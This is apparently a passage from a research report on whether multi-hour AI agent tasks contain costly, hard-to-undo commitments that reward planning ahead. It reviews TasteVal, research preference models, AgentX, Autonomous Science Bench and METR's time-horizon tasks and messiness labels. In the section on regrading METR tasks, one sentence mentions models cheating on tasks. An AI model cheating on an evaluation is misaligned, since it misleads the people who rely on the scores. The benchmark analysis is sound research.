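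The bugs were also found late and wasted a lot of compute, so a count of such failures in long tasks would include them. In Marin's case, the repeated cooldown added far more compute than the missing component did. But nobody chose the bugs over a better alternative, so thinking harder about the design wouldn't have prevented them. Lookahead could have helped in deciding which checks to make and how early. If SmolLM3's poor scores had been recognisable after 250 billion tokens instead of 1 trillion, the abandoned run would have wasted about 6,000 GPU-hours instead of 25,000.

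## Choosing experiments on a fixed compute budget: TasteVal and research preference models

Before SmolLM3's main run, its developers had to decide which small test runs were worth the GPU-hours. Anyone who does research on a fixed compute budget faces the same choice repeatedly. A single experiment rarely commits the researcher to anything, because they can ignore a bad result and go back to an older version of the code. But they can't recover the GPU-hours it used, which leaves fewer for other experiments. Looking ahead would help if the best use of the next hour depended on what it made possible several experiments later.

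People at AI companies still seemed to be making these decisions in early 2026. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment of how four leading AI companies use agents internally. METR saw no sign that any of the four let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget, though this doesn't establish that none did. The assessment also covers only February and March, before the strongest models discussed below came out.

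### Forty hours on one GPU

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The benchmark, released in October, has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text, fine-tuning a model, and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model under test plays the Researcher. It reads the task, describes an experiment in words, reads the report that comes back, and decides what to try next. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs all the code. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, so differences in the results should come from the choice of experiments. Each run gets 40 hours of busy time on one Nvidia H100 GPU and ends after 120 hours of real time, even if GPU time remains. The Researcher can think for any length of time within those 120 hours.

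For comparison, 24 human experts did the Researcher's job with the same Coder and the same budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they didn't use. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but every language counts equally towards the score. The Coder then trains a small model on the selection with a fixed program. In the published example, the first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing out, as a baseline for later ideas.

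At least one choice in this task benefits from planning. The rules allow the Researcher to have an existing language model rate the quality of every document in the pool. Suppose this would take 4 of the 40 hours. Every later selection could use the ratings. But rating documents doesn't produce a score, so a Researcher that always wanted the best result from its next experiment would never do it. The Researcher could easily limit the risk of wasting those hours by rating a small sample, training on it, and rating the rest only if the ratings helped. Rating documents this way is also common practice, so an experienced researcher would think of it without working out any consequences.

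### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is the compute the human baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If the baseline takes 40 GPU-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

Because two runs rarely end with the same score, the multiplier is the weaker run's full 40-hour budget divided by the time the stronger run took to first reach the weaker run's final score. Each run does one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't mean that the model would need only half as many GPUs in a large cluster, where many experiments run at once.

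Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models in the main comparison, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mostly because results differ between tasks, often by orders of magnitude. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

Among leading models, the compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores regardless of the compute used to reach them, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. At these rates, the compute multiplier grows 16-fold in a year and the performance multiplier grows 1.8-fold.

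The measures can differ like this because scores tend to rise quickly at first and then slowly. For example, an expert might reach 0.9 after 20 hours and need another 20 to reach 1, while a somewhat better run might reach 1 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. That run would have a compute multiplier of 2 but a performance multiplier of only 1.1. The real figures for Opus 5.5 are similar, with a performance multiplier of 1.14. It outperforms the experts mostly by reaching a good solution sooner.

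### What a poor experiment costs

Opus 5.5 proposed an average of 23.62 experiments per run, and an automatic monitor rejected 0.52 of them before they used any GPU time. Dividing the 40-hour budget among the remaining 23.1 gives about 1.7 hours per experiment, or 4% of the budget. The best human runs averaged 48.75 proposed experiments and 5.62 rejections, which leaves about 0.9 hours for each remaining experiment, or 2%. Models may not have tested fewer ideas, though. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, put several training runs into a single experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

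A typical bad experiment therefore leaves about 96% of the budget unspent. The Researcher can also watch an experiment's progress and cancel it, and can submit an earlier result at the end if nothing later was better. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, in which scoring typically takes under ten minutes and every experiment fits on one GPU. As a result, almost everything except the hours spent can be undone. A Researcher could still ruin a run by spending 30 hours on one doomed idea, but only if it ignored many warnings.

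There is little sign that early sacrifices paid off later in these tasks. If they had, some models should have started badly and finished well, but when Jaffe and Sherburn cut off every run at 5 hours, the models ranked almost the same as at 40 hours (rank correlation 0.94). The later hours matter a little more for newer models. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after hour 30 in 43% of its runs, and GPT-5 did so in 21%. Older models such as o1 often struggled to get far beyond their first solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting that solution's settings.

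Most of the progress also came from fairly small steps. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Nearly all either tuned a known recipe or combined published methods. A few changed the structure of a published method. None introduced a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. On such tasks, an agent can make a lot of progress by trying the most promising change, keeping it if it works, and repeating.

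In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varies when only the random seed changes. They later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Models neglected this step, and Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Measuring the noise doesn't raise the score, and it helps only by preventing bad decisions later. It is also textbook advice, and people who do it probably do so out of habit.

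In an extra experiment on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn created something closer to a real commitment by withholding the scoring method and the validation scores, so the Researcher had to find its own way to judge progress. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to match its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting test sets often predicted the real scores poorly.

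The problems caused by a misleading test set surface late, because nothing in the run indicates that anything is wrong. Every later choice relies on the test set, so correcting the mistake means revisiting the experiments that were misjudged because of it. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the results don't separate the effect of poor test sets from the effect of having less information.

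Jaffe and Sherburn also tried making Opus 5.0 think more. The model couldn't sit idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment, and it searched the literature much more widely. It reached the same scores with 1.38 times less compute, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. Even a real improvement might come from the wider reading rather than from planning ahead.

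### Ranking candidates before running them

Agents can usually think of many more experiments than they have the compute to run. In *AI Research Preference Models* (August 2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues tested whether a language model can pick out the good ones in advance. A *research preference model* ranks candidate experiments before the agent commits its budget to one.

Foster and colleagues added a research preference model to AIRA-dojo, a program that improves machine-learning solutions. At each step, AIRA-dojo takes the solution with the best validation score so far, has a language model propose a change, runs the new version, and records its score. The researchers had it propose 15 versions at each step and run only one, which the preference model chose in a knockout tournament, comparing two candidates at a time. The preference model could read the candidates' plans and code,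 along with earlier solutions and their scores.

One version of the preference model only reasoned about the candidates, while the other could also run pilot experiments for five minutes before choosing, for instance by training on part of the data. Each agent worked on 20 tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU, and repeated every task ten times. A benchmark score of 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark was released, and 0 is the worst score of any agent.

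| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At random (the unaided agent) | 0.684 | 0% |
| By reasoning | 0.711 | 42% |
| With pilot runs | 0.729 | 70% |
| With an oracle that knows every validation score | 0.748 | 100% |

The last column shows each improvement as a fraction of the oracle's, which is 0.064 (0.748 − 0.684). The improvement was 0.027 with reasoning and 0.045 with pilot runs.

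These gains look useful, but the evidence for them is weak. A randomly chosen run with either preference model beat a randomly chosen unaided run about 59% of the time, and both 95% intervals start barely above 50%. With either model, the agent matched the unaided agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours.

Pilot runs gave the preference model more information, but they used up part of the same 24 hours. The agent with pilots therefore fell behind the others early on, then overtook them and had the better final result. In a separate analysis, though, pilots that left out the learning rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation led to worse choices, because the full solutions often depended on those parts.

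### A perfect greedy choice

The oracle runs all 15 candidates without counting the extra time and keeps the one with the best validation score. This choice is greedy, though made with perfect information, so the 70% is not a share of all possible improvement. Foster and colleagues describe the oracle as a ceiling for "greedy child selection", where a child is a new version of an existing solution.

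An invented example shows what the oracle would miss:

| Candidate | Score now | Best score after two more changes |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Q | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The oracle picks P, while an agent that could foresee the results two steps ahead would pick Q and finish 0.07 higher. Even if AIRA-dojo ran Q, it would normally keep improving P, because it always builds on the highest-scoring solution so far.

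Nobody has measured how often real candidates resemble Q. If such candidates are rare, the oracle's 0.748 is close to the best any selection method could achieve with these candidates, but if they are common, an agent that looks further ahead might do much better than the oracle. To find out for a few tasks, one could run every candidate, continue from each for several more steps, and check how often the immediate winner is still ahead at the end. This would take a great deal of compute, which is presumably why Foster and colleagues didn't do it.

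They did come closer in a preliminary test. They took 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier AIRA-dojo runs and asked preference models which candidate in each pair had eventually led to the better result, counting later improvements to it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The best combination of three models was right 69% of the time using reasoning alone. A single model with pilot runs was right 79% of the time when it had five minutes and 84% when it had four hours.

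This suggests that models can recognise a promising starting point to some extent. But the earlier runs were also greedy. They spent more time improving candidates that scored well immediately, which gave those candidates more chances to reach a high score. They may have spent too little time on a candidate like Q to reveal how good it could become. A preference model could therefore do well on this test just by predicting the immediate scores.

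### Predicting results, and remembering them

Looking ahead depends on predicting how experiments will turn out. Kanke's *rTaste* tested this with six models and seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model read a paper and proposed five small experiments. It then estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments. In 38% of cases, the top-ranked experiment was the one that three AI auditors valued most, compared with the 20% expected from random picks. Kanke found no evidence that the top-ranked experiment was better than the one the model had listed first, and the two were the same in 47% of cases. The forecasts beat a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals made forecasts about as good. Because every experiment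 was attempted regardless of rank, the rankings did not affect how compute was used, and a model might take more care if they did.

TasteVal includes a similar test, in which Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, given the earlier results in each run. A naive forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between that forecast's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. Errors would add up over a longer sequence, because predicting the third experiment from now means guessing the results of the next two. An agent that predicts its next result this imprecisely may therefore be right to plan only one experiment ahead.

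Records of past experiments appear to help a model choose experiments more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours to produce. They use *research world model* to mean a language model that predicts how much a proposed change will improve the result. When the model could choose only 3 of 16 candidates, it often missed the best one. Reading records from the same setting cut the average loss from such misses by 58%, and reading records only from other settings cut it by 52%. Over eight rounds with 24 experiments in total, records from the same setting raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. In one setting, turning the model's reasoning effort up from low to maximum raised the correlation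 between predicted and actual rankings of candidates only from 0.61 to 0.65. With records and low effort, the correlation was 0.89.

SmolLM3's developers had the same advantage. They remembered the trouble with the previous model, so they prepared early for long documents. An agent with good records may need little lookahead, at least for experiments that resemble old ones.

All the experiments in a setting started from the same reference version, so no experiment built on another or made another possible. An experiment could still be worth running for the information it provided. Wang and colleagues leave open how an agent should weigh an immediate improvement against knowledge that would help with later decisions.

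### Experiments that make others possible

Experiments do depend on each other in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which built a replay from 473 past experiments by AgentX, a system of agents that improves commercial recommendation models. A selection method picks up to 20 experiments, one at a time, and receives the recorded result after each pick. An experiment that continues an earlier one or combines several becomes available only after the method has picked everything it builds on. One method used a fixed rotation of experiment types and let an agent choose each experiment of the given type. It stayed competitive with a method that shifted towards the types that had worked best and with one that let the agent choose freely. No method was consistently ahead. In the largest setting, even random picks found a better result on average than the fixed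 rotation.

The agents left some options unexplored, so these results don't show that planning a series of experiments is pointless. The largest setting has 348 experiments, 83 of which are combinations. In nine runs, the agents never picked all the experiments that any one combination needed, so no combination became available. The fixed rotation preferred combinations, but this could help only after the experiments they needed had been picked.

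Planning for a combination might have helped in a smaller setting with 21 experiments. The best recorded result there combines two earlier experiments, so a method could reach it in three picks, but the actual runs took between 7 and 20. Agents that chose freely averaged 10.7 picks, compared with 14.7 for the fixed rotation and 18 for random picks, but each method had only three runs. Three picks is also an unfair standard, since nobody could have known in advance which two experiments would combine so well.

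In the largest setting, ignoring the combinations may have been sensible. Among the system's real experiments there, only 5 of 120 combinations (4%) beat everything they had built on, compared with 7 of the 77 experiments (9%) that continued a single earlier one. Picking two experiments just to make such a combination possible looks like a poor use of the budget, unless the two are worth running anyway.

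Yang and colleagues suggest comparing methods that score an experiment only by its expected result with methods that also score the combinations it makes possible. This would test lookahead directly, and it would need no new training runs because the replay uses recorded results.

### When the budget comes in large pieces

Mistakes are harder to correct when a budget allows only a few decisions. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) has six tasks built from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. The agent orders measurements in three or four rounds of a fixed size and can't measure the same design twice. At the end, it submits a program that predicts results for designs it hasn't measured. It passes if it measured enough good designs and the program is good enough. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 13 of 18 trials (72%), and the ten agents together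 passed 51 of 180.

In one task, the agent searches for variants of a protein that respond to lead but not to zinc. It gets three batches of ten measurements, and to pass, at least 21 of the 30 variants must be hits. An agent with no hits in its first batch has already failed, because only 20 measurements remain. One with three hits would need 18 of the next 20. In trials that passed, 70% of the first batch were hits on average. Trials that failed reached that rate only in the last batch. Opus 5.5 learned to predict the results well in all three of its trials but failed each one, with 16, 19 and 17 hits.

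The agents knew the target from the start, so they could have worked out that they would miss it if they used a whole batch to explore. But they couldn't have worked out from the target which ten variants to order. They probably chose most of the successful first batches by reading the list of available variants shrewdly. A fixed strategy of ordering the variants with the longest combinations of changes, regardless of the results, finds enough hits on this task. It fails only because it doesn't learn to predict anything.

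Greedy choice is at more of a disadvantage in another task, where the agent looks for metal oxides that catalyze oxygen production well. It can measure mixtures of two or three metals, but its program must rank mixtures of four. Wen and Liu tried a greedy strategy that exploited the best results so far. The resulting program scored 0.407 on ranking the unseen mixtures, compared with 0.497 for a strategy that spread its measurements evenly. Neither reached the pass mark of 0.55, and the even spread also found only about a third of the good catalysts required.

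The agents' failures on this task follow the greedy pattern. Of the 17 failed trials, 13 had found enough good catalysts and failed only on the predictions. A greedy agent would notice no problem while measuring, because its hit rate would look high. By the time it wrote the program, it would have no budget left to fill the gaps.

A simple way to avoid much of this trouble is to cover the range of possibilities first and then concentrate on the best areas, a rule that Wen and Liu note a domain scientist would recognise. Statisticians have also turned the trade-off into formulas. One of these, the upper confidence bound, scores each option by its predicted result plus a bonus for uncertainty, so an option can score highly because it looks good or because nobody has explored it. On a task about magnetic alloys, a strategy based on this formula passed all 12 of Wen and Liu's checks when they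 gave it a suitable prediction model. The strategy ranks options only for the next measurement and doesn't plan the experiments after it.

TasteVal could use this design to test planning more directly. If the Researcher had to submit its experiments in three or four batches and saw results only after each batch, a poor batch would use up a third or a quarter of the budget instead of 4%. A larger gap between models would then suggest that some plan their budgets better, although it could also mean that some are better at designing experiments without feedback.

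Here is how the main decisions do on the four tests, again with rough verdicts:

| Decision | Late cost? | Costly to reverse? | Foreseeable? | No standard rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one poor experiment (TasteVal) | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Rely on a home-made test set (TasteVal, scoring hidden) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Build on the best immediate score (AIRA-dojo) | Probably | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
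| Skip the experiments that a combination needs (AgentX) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| Use up the first batch on exploration (lead sensor) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Measure only near the best results (oxygen catalysts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two decisions are hard to reverse only because the rules fix the number of measurements. A real laboratory could often pay for another batch, and a company could find another 40 GPU-hours fairly easily. Finding the compute to repeat a months-long training run would be harder.

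## How many multi-hour benchmark tasks contain costly commitments: METR's labels

The cases so far can't show how common costly commitments are, because most were picked for their difficult decisions. Finding out requires a broad collection of tasks that weren't picked this way, with a record of which ones allow mistakes that are hard to undo, and METR's task suite comes closest to that.

### How METR measures the length of a task

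Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested models on 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time for a skilled human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Make a trading simulator 30 times faster by writing code for a GPU (8 hours) |
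| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible |

A program scores every task. METR timed the HCAST tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, if two people succeed in 4 and 9 hours, the length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length instead. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent succeeds if it matches their average score.

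METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Suppose half the people who try a task make an early mistake that they can't undo, and the rest finish in eight hours. METR would rate this as an eight-hour task, the same as one without the risk of that mistake. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts would raise the models' results by 28% to 47%.

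Those results are *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

*t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5. If *β* is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

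OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks by November 2026. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Labels for mistakes that are hard to undo

Kwa and colleagues worried that their tasks were tidier than real work. Two contractors and a researcher therefore labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or unclear scoring. A task's messiness score is the number of labels that apply to it. Three of the labels concern mistakes that are hard to undo:

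- *Resource limited.* Success depends on a resource that the agent can use only once and can't easily replenish, such as a fixed number of queries to a program that checks answers. Using this resource wisely must matter more than using the ordinary limits on time, tokens and money wisely.
- *Not easily resettable.* The agent would find it difficult to get everything that matters back to its starting state, even if it had avoided obviously terrible actions such as deleting all its files. A reset counts as easy only if the agent can do it without having planned for it.
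- *Irreversible mistake availability.* The labeller imagines a fairly weak but qualified person, at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field, who is new to the task. The label applies if this person has a more than 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of their work that permanently lowers the score they could achieve.

All three concern whether a mistake is hard to undo, which is only one of the four tests. They would apply equally to a subtle choice that causes trouble hours later and to a blunder that the agent notices at once. They also don't distinguish a mistake that takes foresight to avoid from one covered in any textbook.

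The labels could also miss some commitments. An agent that has spent six of its eight hours on a badly designed program can still delete everything and return to the start, so the task counts as easily resettable. Whether the bad design counts as an irreversible mistake depends on how the labeller treats the time limit. With unlimited time, the agent could start again and still get full marks, but with two hours left it probably couldn't. The resource label doesn't cover the lost hours either, because it excludes ordinary limits such as time.

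Counting these labels would therefore give only a rough estimate of the number of costly commitments. It would work best for tasks like the search for lead sensors, where every measurement uses up part of a fixed allowance.

### What METR found

HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

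Agents did worse on messier HCAST tasks than task length would predict. Each additional label lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a task with a score of 8 would have a success rate 39 points lower than an average task of the same length. The straight-line fit is rough, and messiness explains about a quarter of the variation. Kwa and colleagues chose properties they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so later models may struggle less with them.

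Messiness didn't slow progress, though. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner half. If the messier tasks required some ability that models weren't acquiring, one would expect slower progress on them.

But all these results are for the 16 labels combined. A task in which the agent can undo every mistake could still score 5 if it is new to the agent, comes from real life, has unclear scoring, requires the agent to find information and provides no way to check an answer. Kwa and colleagues plot total scores against task length, but they don't give the share of tasks with each label, either overall or for long tasks. The plot shows that messier tasks tend to be longer, but not whether the three labels for hard-to-undo mistakes contribute to this.

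If all 16 labels were equally common, each would apply to 20% of the tasks (3.2/16). The labels for limited resources and irreversible mistakes are probably rarer. Kwa and colleagues write that few HCAST tasks "saliently involve making efficient use of a limited resource", and that very few tasks in any of the three collections penalize a single mistake, other than submitting an answer too early.

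They say this is partly to limit the cost of timing humans, which was already high. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total, which would cost about $363,000 at $143.61 an hour, the figure the paper uses elsewhere for an expert's time. Irreversible mistakes would make each successful attempt more expensive. Suppose 60% of people succeed at an eight-hour task, and those who fail also use the full eight hours. METR would pay for about 13 hours of work per success. If irreversible mistakes caused half of the people who would otherwise have succeeded to fail, METR would pay for about 27 hours per success.

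In a later note on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors at METR called building and timing the tasks "super expensive". According to the note, most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so researchers estimated their lengths.

Even if METR published the share for each label, the figures for long tasks would be imprecise. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and half of those were presumably the RE-Bench tasks. METR (2026) raised the number to 31 in January, when it expanded the suite to 228 tasks. If 3 of the 31 (about 10%) allowed irreversible mistakes, the share among similar tasks in general could plausibly be from 2% to 26%.

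### Indirect evidence from failures and difficulty

Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs by two older OpenAI models and classified what went wrong.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
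| Total | 31 | 32 |

Poor planning, which includes choosing the wrong tool, accounts for 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's. That is a difference of only two runs, which is no evidence that planning matters more once models get past simpler obstacles. Most of the failures look like problems that an agent could have fixed by persisting or checking its work. The categories don't show when a problem became visible, though, so some of the reasoning errors could have been early mistakes whose effects appeared later.

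If costly commitments became much more important in tasks lasting several hours, those tasks might be harder for models than their length suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines how difficulty relates to the time humans take, using 26 models and 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling adds about the same difficulty.

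There is no obvious jump for multi-hour tasks, but with so few of them, a jump would be hard to see. One would also expect a steady rise from ordinary mistakes, since longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong.

### Regrading the tasks with GPT-5.4

In 2026, a researcher used METR's data to investigate why models find some tasks much easier than others of the same length. GPT-5.4 entered the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools that an agent would have, and graded the task on about 25 properties. Most of the grades were a simple yes or no. Four of the properties bear on lookahead:

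| Property | A task has it if... |
|---|---|
| Cheap reset | the agent can't get into a state that is hard to recover from |
| No backtracking | the agent is unlikely to have to discard a partly working solution and try a fundamentally different approach |
| Free choice of architecture | the agent builds something substantial from scratch and can choose between different structures |
| Hill climbing | the agent can estimate its score, can improve it in small steps, and is unlikely to have to backtrack |

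Hill climbing is nearly the same as greedy choice. If tasks that reward looking ahead were especially hard for models, models should do better than expected on tasks suited to hill climbing.

The researcher compared the grades with how far the success rates of four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6) were above or below the rates predicted from each task's length. Only one property tested, whether an agent could solve the task by combining known approaches, had a significant link in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of three measures. The researcher had thought three properties were the most promising, including a broader one that covered both hill climbing with known approaches and simple routine tasks. All three had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction.

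The researcher still believes that models are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and mostly blames the method and the data for the lack of a clear result. Some definitions were vague, and the researcher checked only a limited number of grades by hand. GPT-5.4 didn't see model solutions, which might have helped it judge how much new thinking a task required. The human times are imprecise, and a model that cheats on a task scores zero even if it could have solved it honestly. METR's tasks are also fairly similar, so a property that matters a lot across all work might make little difference within the suite.

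Researchers could also miss a real effect because the property is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks allow irreversible mistakes, and this lowers the success rate on those five by 20 points. If success rates otherwise differ from their predictions by about 30 points (one standard deviation), the estimate of the effect would have a margin of error of about 27 points. A researcher would probably find no significant effect, even before correcting for the false alarms that can come from testing 25 properties.

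The comparison also misses any effect that slows people and models equally. If a poor early choice adds four hours to a four-hour task for the people who succeed, METR rates the task at eight hours. Models may then do as well on it as on other eight-hour tasks, so the choice would seem to make no difference. The comparison would detect only mistakes that hurt models more than people or that make people fail outright.

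The regrading doesn't supply the missing count either, because the write-up doesn't give the number of tasks with each property. The most useful figure would be the number of multi-hour tasks in which the agent can choose its own architecture and will probably have to abandon its first approach. Someone could then check whether the problem with the first approach appears early or late in those tasks.

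### Why these tasks rarely charge for late costs

METR's tasks are easy to score, give agents a clean start and end at a fixed point. METR had good reasons for these choices, but each one tends to exclude decisions that cause problems later.

The fixed end probably matters most. In the earlier example with two designs, the three extra hours on B are worth spending only if a later requirement might force a switch from A. If the task ends when the agent submits its program, no requirement can arrive afterwards, so A is the right choice even if switching would take a thousand hours. An agent that builds B gets the same score for more work, or a lower score if it runs out of time. SlopCodeBench is an exception because it makes agents extend their own programs.

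A choice can still cause extra work later in the same task, but that work takes time to grow. In the example, when switching away from A took more effort the more had been built on it, B was better only if the requirement arrived more than six hours after the choice. In an eight-hour task, this could happen only for choices made in the first two hours.

Automatic scoring has a similar effect. A program can easily check whether code gives the right output or runs fast enough, but checking whether another programmer could add a feature to it next year is much harder. Kwa and colleagues note that automatic scoring also limits the form a solution can take. That makes tasks less open-ended and can settle decisions about formats and interfaces before the agent starts.

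Human reviewers can immediately mark a solution down for some problems that would otherwise appear only later. Kwa and colleagues tried this with a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories. The repository's maintainers graded each solution by whether they would accept it, and gave zero to anything that was wrong and needed a fundamental redesign. On one issue, a maintainer took 20 minutes to write a solution that was ready to use. A contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25, meaning the solution still needed minor changes. The sample is too small to show how often this happens. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions later work in which agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an algorithm. Part of that drop may be due to code that is hard to extend, along with missing documentation and untidiness.

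METR's tasks are self-contained, so they leave out the problems that earlier decisions cause later in a project. People also attempt them with little or no previous knowledge of the code. In a real project, programmers spend much of their time working around choices that somebody made years ago, and they can see what those choices led to. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the repository issues, which gives some idea of how much this knowledge helps. An agent in a new environment has no project history from which to learn which kinds of decision tend to cause problems.

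Long tasks in METR's suite require steps that depend on each other. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. This requires a good memory and persistence but little lookahead, because the feedback after each fix shows what to work on next.

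One RE-Bench task, the Scaling Law Experiment, resembles the decisions that Marin's developers face before a long training run. The agent must predict the best model size and number of training steps for a given amount of compute, using only experiments that are at least 50 times smaller. A poor prediction looks fine until the task is scored. But the agent can refit its formula as often as it likes before submitting, and nobody trains a large model using the prediction, so no training run has to be restarted if it is wrong.

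The table applies the four tests to this decision and some others in METR's tasks. The limited-queries row describes a type of task. All the verdicts are rough.

| Decision | Late cost? | Costly to reverse? | Foreseeable? | No standard rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer too early (HCAST) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use up a limited number of queries | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trust a poor extrapolation (Scaling Law Experiment) | Yes | No, until submission | Partly | Partly |
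| Write fast code that is hard to extend (trading simulator) | No, the task ends first | No | Yes | No |

Submitting too early comes closest to being a hard-to-undo mistake that many of the tasks share. An agent can avoid it by following the rule "check your answer first", so avoiding it doesn't test lookahead. Tasks that limit the number of queries are better candidates for testing lookahead. An agent might benefit from saving some queries for the end, when it has better answers to test, and how many to save could depend on what it expects to learn before then.

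### Do METR's longer tasks change this?

The newer tasks at least leave more time for late costs to appear. With the same invented numbers as before, a design choice made in the first 21 hours of a 27-hour task could become costly enough to justify design B, compared with only the first two hours of the eight-hour task. The older suite couldn't measure such long horizons well. It has no tasks longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026), and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

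But a longer task doesn't necessarily contain a costly commitment. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so the arguments about automatic scoring and a fixed end still apply. An agent could reach a 27-hour horizon by taking good next steps, testing its work often and correcting its mistakes. So we can't tell from the horizon whether the agent also looks ahead, or whether the tasks gave it any reason to.

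METR's more open-ended tasks are a more promising place to look for costly commitments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

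Designing an evaluation can involve commitments that are hard to undo. A flaw in the scoring might not appear until somebody has built the tasks, paid people to attempt them and run several models, and fixing it could mean repeating all of that. An experienced researcher could foresee some of these problems and would presumably mark a design down for them. But a design could also be useless because it is dull, impractical or too similar to an existing one, so the result doesn't show that the models failed to look ahead.

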